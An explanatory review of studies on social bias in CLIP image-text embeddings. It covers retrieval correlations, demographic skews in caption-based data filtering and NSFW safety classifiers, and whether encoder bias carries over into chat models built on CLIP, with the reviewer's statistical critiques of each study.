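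Image generators can use CLIP to screen finished pictures. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) describes the safety checker that comes with Stable Diffusion v1.5. It compares each picture with 17 undisclosed concepts in CLIP's text space and returns a black image if the picture is too similar to any of them. This checker acts on CLIP features in ordinary use, unlike emotion steering inside a generator, which requires a deliberate edit.

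According to the survey *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025), most chat models that accept pictures encode them with a vision transformer trained with CLIP's objective, and many later ones use SigLIP. SigLIP's loss treats each image-text pair separately as a match or a mismatch, while CLIP's compares pairs across the whole batch. *Where To Look?* (2026) also describes SigLIP encoders as widely used in recent models. The table combines details from *Counting Circuits* (2026) and *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026).

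| Chat model | Image encoder |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
| Gemma 3 (4B and 12B) | SigLIP-style |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | SigLIP 2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | a vision transformer with mostly local attention |
| InternVL3.5 | InternViT |

OpenAI's 2021 encoder is still used in data filters, while newer chat models tend to have a successor or a different encoder. Even when a model's encoder is known, its weights may differ from the published ones. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Qwen's developers started from the published SigLIP 2 weights and trained them further. They also feed vectors from several of the encoder's layers into the language model, so editing a valence direction only in the encoder's final output would leave the vectors from earlier layers unchanged.

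### Do search results follow the embedding?

In *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, Ghate and colleagues tested whether a picture with negative associations also retrieves negative words. They used faces from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects reported their own race and gender. All the faces had neutral expressions and white backgrounds, which avoids two of the main problems with collections such as FairFace. The researchers blended pairs of faces within each of six groups (Asian, Black and White men and women), which gave about 5,000 artificial faces per group, and drew 1,000 from each. The resulting 6,000 faces derive from fewer than 600 people.

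For each face, they calculated the single-category effect size using the 25 most positive and 25 most negative words in the NRC-VAD lexicon. They then placed about 20,000 words in neutral sentences, ranked them by cosine similarity to the face, and averaged the human valence ratings of the top 500. Finally, they computed the rank correlation between the effect size and this average across the 1,000 faces in a group.

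Seven further experiments reversed the search, replaced the faces with OASIS pictures, or measured how often the results belonged to a certain social group instead of how pleasant they were. The table shows the average correlations for two CLIP models (ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14) and BLIP-2, another image-text model.

| Search from | Items retrieved | Measured in the results | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
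| OASIS picture | words | valence | 0.84 |
| word | OASIS pictures | valence | 0.87 |
| face | words | valence | 0.81 |
| group name | OASIS pictures | valence | 0.78 |
| face | group names | share of each group | 0.94 |
| group name | faces | share of each group | 0.76 |
| OASIS picture | group names | share of each group | 0.91 |
| word | faces | share of each group | 0.78 |

The first two rows are a baseline without social groups, with one result per model and an average of 0.86. The other six experiments gave one result for each combination of model and group. That makes 6 + 108 = 114 analyses, with an average correlation of 0.83 and a standard deviation of 0.10.

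Black women had the most negative associations (−1.43), followed by Black men (−1.31). White men scored 0.44, White women 0.45 and Asian women 1.21. These values are standardised, so they show the order of the groups but not the size of the gaps. Even if the six groups had almost identical associations, their standardised scores would have a standard deviation of 1.

The order also differs from that in the 131-model study, in which photographs of African Americans were on average slightly closer to pleasant words. This may be because the new scores combine comparisons of faces with words and of group names with OASIS pictures. In the second comparison, the Ku Klux Klan photographs could again shift Black people's scores towards the unpleasant end.

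The correlations varied between groups. When BLIP-2 used group names to retrieve OASIS pictures, the correlation was 0.86 for White women but 0.51 for Asian men and 0.53 for Black men. When it used group names to retrieve faces, the correlation was 0.86 for Black women and 0.53 for White women. Ghate and colleagues suggest that writers rarely specify "white" because they treat it as the default, and that phrases such as "Asian men" are rare in text, so the models learn them less well.

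A low correlation doesn't mean the results are fairer. If every phrase for Black men retrieved equally unpleasant pictures, the correlation wouldn't reflect this, because the unpleasantness wouldn't vary between phrases.

The larger CLIP model showed stronger correlations. In the baseline, ViT-L/14 reached up to 0.88, compared with 0.80 for ViT-B/32. For White women's faces and words, the figures were 0.88 and 0.78. The researchers see a risk that bias will carry over more strongly as models grow. But they compared only two sizes of CLIP, and in the baseline a higher correlation means that pleasant pictures retrieve pleasant words more reliably.

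### How much of the correlation is built in?

The effect size and the search results both come from the same cosines. Suppose the similarity between a face x and a word w with valence $v_w$ is

$$\cos(x,w)=a_x+\beta_x v_w+\text{noise}$$

where $\beta_x$ measures how much the face favours pleasant words. The difference that the association test measures is then $\beta_x$ times the valence gap between the two word lists. The search keeps the top 2.5% of words. If valence and noise follow bell curves with standard deviations s and σ, the average valence of the retrieved words is about

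$$\bar V_x\approx \bar v+2.34\,\frac{\beta_x s^2}{\sqrt{\beta_x^2s^2+\sigma^2}}$$

This also rises with $\beta_x$, so both measures rank the faces in nearly the same order. The same would happen with any other property that affects the cosines, such as the size of the things the words name. Correlations fall below 1 mainly because the 50 extreme words don't perfectly represent the other 20,000.

The formula shows how a search can amplify a small association. With invented values of 0.2 for s, 0.02 for σ and 0.02 for $\beta_x$, a word one standard deviation more pleasant than average has a cosine only 0.004 higher, yet the average valence of the 500 retrieved words rises by about 0.09, almost half a standard deviation.

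Two details of the design add to the built-in agreement. First, the search can retrieve the same 50 words or pictures that define the effect size. This overlap matters little among 20,000 words, but OASIS has only 900 pictures. Second, the search keeps 500 of those pictures, so more than half of the collection counts as a result, whereas someone using a search engine might look at the first ten.

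One part of the appendix suggests that the researchers used only the 25 most pleasant and 25 most unpleasant items as queries for the baseline. If both measures only separated these two halves and ordered the items randomly within each, the rank correlation would already be 0.75, not far below the reported 0.86.

Ghate and colleagues don't claim full causal proof, but their result is still useful for systems that rank only by cosine similarity, because these have no later stage that could remove a group difference in the embedding. However, the correlation of 0.83 doesn't give the size of the difference in the results. The queries were also sentences such as "This is the word happy", and a search for "a nurse" might depend much less on valence. Repeating the procedure with a neutral property of words would show how much of the correlation is specific to valence.

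### What CLIP removes from training data

Filtering by caption match is a more consequential use because it determines which pictures later models learn from. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, audited this step in DataComp, a benchmark for building image-text datasets. They took 12.8 million pairs from its CommonPool collection, used CLIP ViT-L/14 to calculate the cosine similarity between each picture and its caption, and kept the 30% of pairs that scored above 0.243.

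Valence can affect this filter's score, even though the filter isn't designed to select for it. If v is a valence direction of length 1, it contributes (I·v)(T·v) to the cosine similarity between picture I and caption T. Suppose CLIP scores a picture of a person as slightly unpleasant (−0.1) and its caption as cheerful (0.1). The contribution is −0.01, which would lower a score of 0.25 to 0.24 and remove the pair. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

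A false but stereotypical caption can also pass a filter more easily than a correct one. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) cite an earlier finding that CLIP matched an image of a female astronaut more closely with "a smiling housewife" than with "an astronaut".

Hong and colleagues found that captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" or "transgender" passed the CLIP filter much less often than captions with other identity words. Filters that remove toxic text show a similar pattern, although CLIP was not trained to detect toxicity. English captions passed 48% of the time, more often than captions in any other language. Data from Western websites also passed more often than data from other websites.

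Hong and colleagues compared pass rates by gender for about 11,000 pictures in which Amazon's face-recognition service had detected exactly one face. Before filtering, the service labelled 42.1% more faces male than female. After filtering, it was 63.9% more, because the pass rate was 3.8 percentage points higher for men. The researchers call this exclusion amplification, meaning that a group that starts with fewer pictures loses a larger share of them. Older women passed less often than older men, but young women passed more often than young men.

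Race fits the pattern less neatly. The researchers grouped the same pictures by their similarity in CLIP to faces of people who had stated their race. The Asian group had the lowest pass rate, followed in increasing order by the White, Latino and Black groups. The White group was the largest, at 66.8% of the pictures, but had the second-lowest pass rate. Black men passed 35% of the time and Black women 29%.

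These comparisons don't show that the filter rejected a picture because of the person in it. Groups may appear on different kinds of websites, and some websites have better captions than others. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the causal question open. One could test it by swapping the identity word in a caption, or by comparing image-caption pairs from the same website.

Unsafe content also passed the CLIP filter. DataComp's data had already gone through separate NSFW filters, but in a sample of about 400,000 pairs, Hong and colleagues still found 4,104 from websites that a commercial service classed as NSFW. The CLIP filter kept 1,038 of these. Of the 4,104 captions, 211 were sexually explicit, and the filter kept 11 of those.

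Only 5% of the explicit captions passed the filters, compared with 30% of all pairs, so matching captions to pictures removed most of them. Hong and colleagues emphasise that the filters didn't remove them all, and estimate that between 250,000 and 450,000 would remain after filtering the full 12.8 billion pairs. That range is too narrow for an estimate based on 11 cases, and a standard interval would run from about 180,000 to 630,000. The researchers counted only English text and didn't examine the pictures.

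Developers also use automatic scorers of pictures' attractiveness to filter training data, pick the best of several generated pictures and reward generators during training. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) audits these scorers and reports that simple audits with synthetic pictures misjudge both the direction and the size of the scorers' bias. That is a reason to repeat tests that use artificial faces, such as those by Hausladen's team, on photographs.

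### Which harmless pictures do safety filters flag?

Leu and colleagues tested three NSFW filters on pictures they treated as harmless, so every flag counted as a false alarm. The first filter is a convolutional network that doesn't use CLIP. The second is a classifier from LAION, which also makes the LAION datasets, with three trained layers on top of a frozen CLIP ViT-L/14. The third is the Stable Diffusion checker, which uses the same frozen encoder but only compares vectors. The table shows how often each filter flagged pictures from Google Conceptual Captions, a web collection.

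| Filter | Women | Men | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, no CLIP | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| LAION classifier, CLIP | 18.5% | 0.7% | 8.4% | 1.9% |
| Stable Diffusion checker, CLIP | 5.5% | 4.1% | 5.2% | 1.6% |

On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, the LAION classifier flagged 5.1% of pictures of women and 0.8% of pictures of men. The Stable Diffusion checker flagged about 1.2% of each. Among 11,685 pictures without people, the LAION classifier flagged one and the checker flagged 131.

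The two CLIP-based filters receive the same information about each picture, so the encoder alone can't explain why one has a gap of 18 percentage points and the other a gap of 1.4. Let Δ be the difference between the average CLIP vectors of women's and men's pictures. For a linear filter with weights w, the average scores of the two groups differ by

$$w\cdot\Delta$$

Δ depends on the encoder, while w is learned when the classifier is trained. If most of the pornographic pictures in the training data show women, a classifier can improve its score by giving weight to Δ. LAION's classifier isn't linear, but it can learn the same shortcut. LAION trained it on about 242,000 pictures and hasn't said how it chose them.

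Leu and colleagues found evidence for such a shortcut by covering random parts of a picture and measuring how the score changed. With the LAION classifier, covering the face usually had the largest effect. In one picture, covering a woman's face changed the score more than covering the man beside her, who showed much more skin. The Stable Diffusion checker was less sensitive to faces but flagged sausages, bananas and doughnuts. These tests change the input, so they show more than a correlation, but the examples are few and the researchers chose them.

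The 18.5% may overstate the classifier's errors. Some of the flagged pictures were suggestive, and a human moderator might have flagged a few of them too. Differences in clothing could also explain part of the gender gap. But most of the flagged pictures of women showed ordinary activities such as sports, eating or posing for a camera.

All three filters flagged lighter-skinned people more often, the opposite of what one would expect if they treated closeness to negative words as a sign of danger. Leu and colleagues advise caution because there were about eight times as many pictures of lighter-skinned people. The smaller group still had 1,048 pictures, so chance can't explain the difference between 8.4% and 1.9%. However, the two groups may differ in their share of women or in clothing.

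Flagging rates also varied by age. The LAION classifier was most likely to flag people aged 15 to 29 (12.3%), while the Stable Diffusion checker was most likely to flag children under 15 (9.1%). Many of the flagged pictures of children showed babies in nappies.

Using the LAION classifier to clean this collection would worsen an existing gender imbalance. The audited pictures included 1.75 men for every woman. Removing 18.5% of the women's pictures and 0.7% of the men's would raise that ratio to about 2.14. The detector that NVIDIA documents appears to be the same model, so the result probably applies to current data pipelines too. NVIDIA advises users to review a sample of scores before choosing a threshold. A sample with equal numbers of women and men would show the difference in removal rates.

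The audit didn't measure how many unsafe pictures the filters missed, partly because downloading such pictures raises ethical problems. In tests by Croce's team, LAION's detector missed almost no unsafe pictures under normal conditions, but it did worse in practice. Hong and colleagues report that a researcher identified thousands of child abuse images in LAION-5B, some of which LAION's classifier hadn't tagged, and that LAION took the dataset down in December 2023.

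*UnsafeBench* (2024) lists both CLIP-based filters among five common ones, along with Q16, MultiHeaded and NudeNet. It also covers newer filters built on chat models such as LLaVA. Since LLaVA-1.5 has a CLIP encoder, a filter based on it still receives CLIP's features, but the language model can weigh them differently. No one seems to have published an audit of these newer filters by gender or skin tone.

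### Does the bias survive further training?

Ramos and colleagues tested whether the bias of a CLIP model predicts the bias of a chat model built on it. They chose ten CLIP models with similar accuracy but different levels of bias. They connected each to the language model Phi-3 and trained only a small adapter between the two, using the same data each time.

In one study, when a CLIP model did better on one gender or skin tone, the chat model built on it didn't reliably do so too. The study measured how evenly the original CLIP models found the right captions for different groups and how unbalanced their face searches were. For the chat models, it measured differences between groups in the accuracy of answers and captions, and how strongly the outputs were linked to gender or skin tone. None of the 28 correlations between the two kinds of measure was significant. The highest was 0.61 (p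 = 0.06), between ethnicity in the CLIP models and skin tone in the chat models.

With ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant. This study would usually detect a true correlation of 0.8 but would miss one of 0.5 more than two-thirds of the time. The results are therefore evidence against a strong and general link but not against a moderate one.

Measurements of bias in the original model are unreliable. Ramos and colleagues compared 29 CLIP models on a whole collection and on groups of similar pictures within it. The models' ranking by gender bias on the whole collection correlated at 0.59 with their ranking on watermarked pictures, but at −0.01 with their ranking on sports pictures. The model with the fourth-lowest bias overall had the highest bias on pictures with guitars. A bias score from one collection therefore can't predict much if the chat model later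 receives different pictures.

The researchers' own explanation is that training an adapter for the same language model makes different encoders converge. To test this, they calculated the similarity of every pair of pictures in each model and then compared these lists between models. The average agreement rose from 0.940 before training to 0.994 after it. But if they compared the lists by cosine, as their description suggests, the figure would be high even for unrelated models. Suppose the similarities in two models average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.06, and the two lists have nothing in common except this average. Their cosine is still

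$$\frac{0.8^2}{0.8^2+0.06^2}\approx 0.994$$

An adapter that makes all pictures look more alike would therefore produce the same rise. Subtracting each list's average first would show whether the models converge.

Other work suggests that differences between encoders survive this kind of training. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained 210 chat models by pairing each of 70 encoders with each of three language models. Before training, they measured how often pictures that are close together in the encoder have captions that are close together in the language model. This measure predicted the finished models' performance with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.90. However, their encoders varied far more than the ten CLIP models, and the study measured performance, not bias.

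The earlier studies that Ramos and colleagues review mostly found that a model's bias after fine-tuning depends more on the fine-tuning data than on the original model. Steed's team found this for language models, and Cabello's team found no consistent effect of the original bias in image-text models. Wang and Russakovsky found that a vision model's original bias mattered when the fine-tuning data was scarce or biased.

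These results are compatible with the strong correlations in search because Ghate and colleagues compared faces within one unchanged model, while Ramos and colleagues compared adapted models with one another. Associations in the embedding should carry over to the results when a system ranks by cosine similarity, as in zero-shot search or caption matching. They should affect a classifier trained on a frozen encoder if they help predict its labels, as seems to have happened with women's faces. They should have the least effect after extensive training on balanced data for a task in which the group is irrelevant.

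Fine-tuning CLIP on specialised data doesn't necessarily remove differences in performance between demographic groups. *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* (2025) compared CLIP before and after fine-tuning on a medical dataset. In both cases, linear probes on its vectors performed better for patients labelled Asian, male or non-Hispanic. Two fairness measures improved for ethnicity and language, but the results varied so much between runs that the evidence of a benefit is weak.

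Ramos and colleagues didn't measure valence, and they don't show whether a chat model describes a face more harshly when its encoder places that face nearer to "criminal". Fraser and Kiritchenko found harsher descriptions of Black people in some scenes, but didn't measure the encoders. A study could combine the two designs by recording each encoder's association scores for a set of matched pictures and testing whether the scores predict the chat model's descriptions of those pictures.
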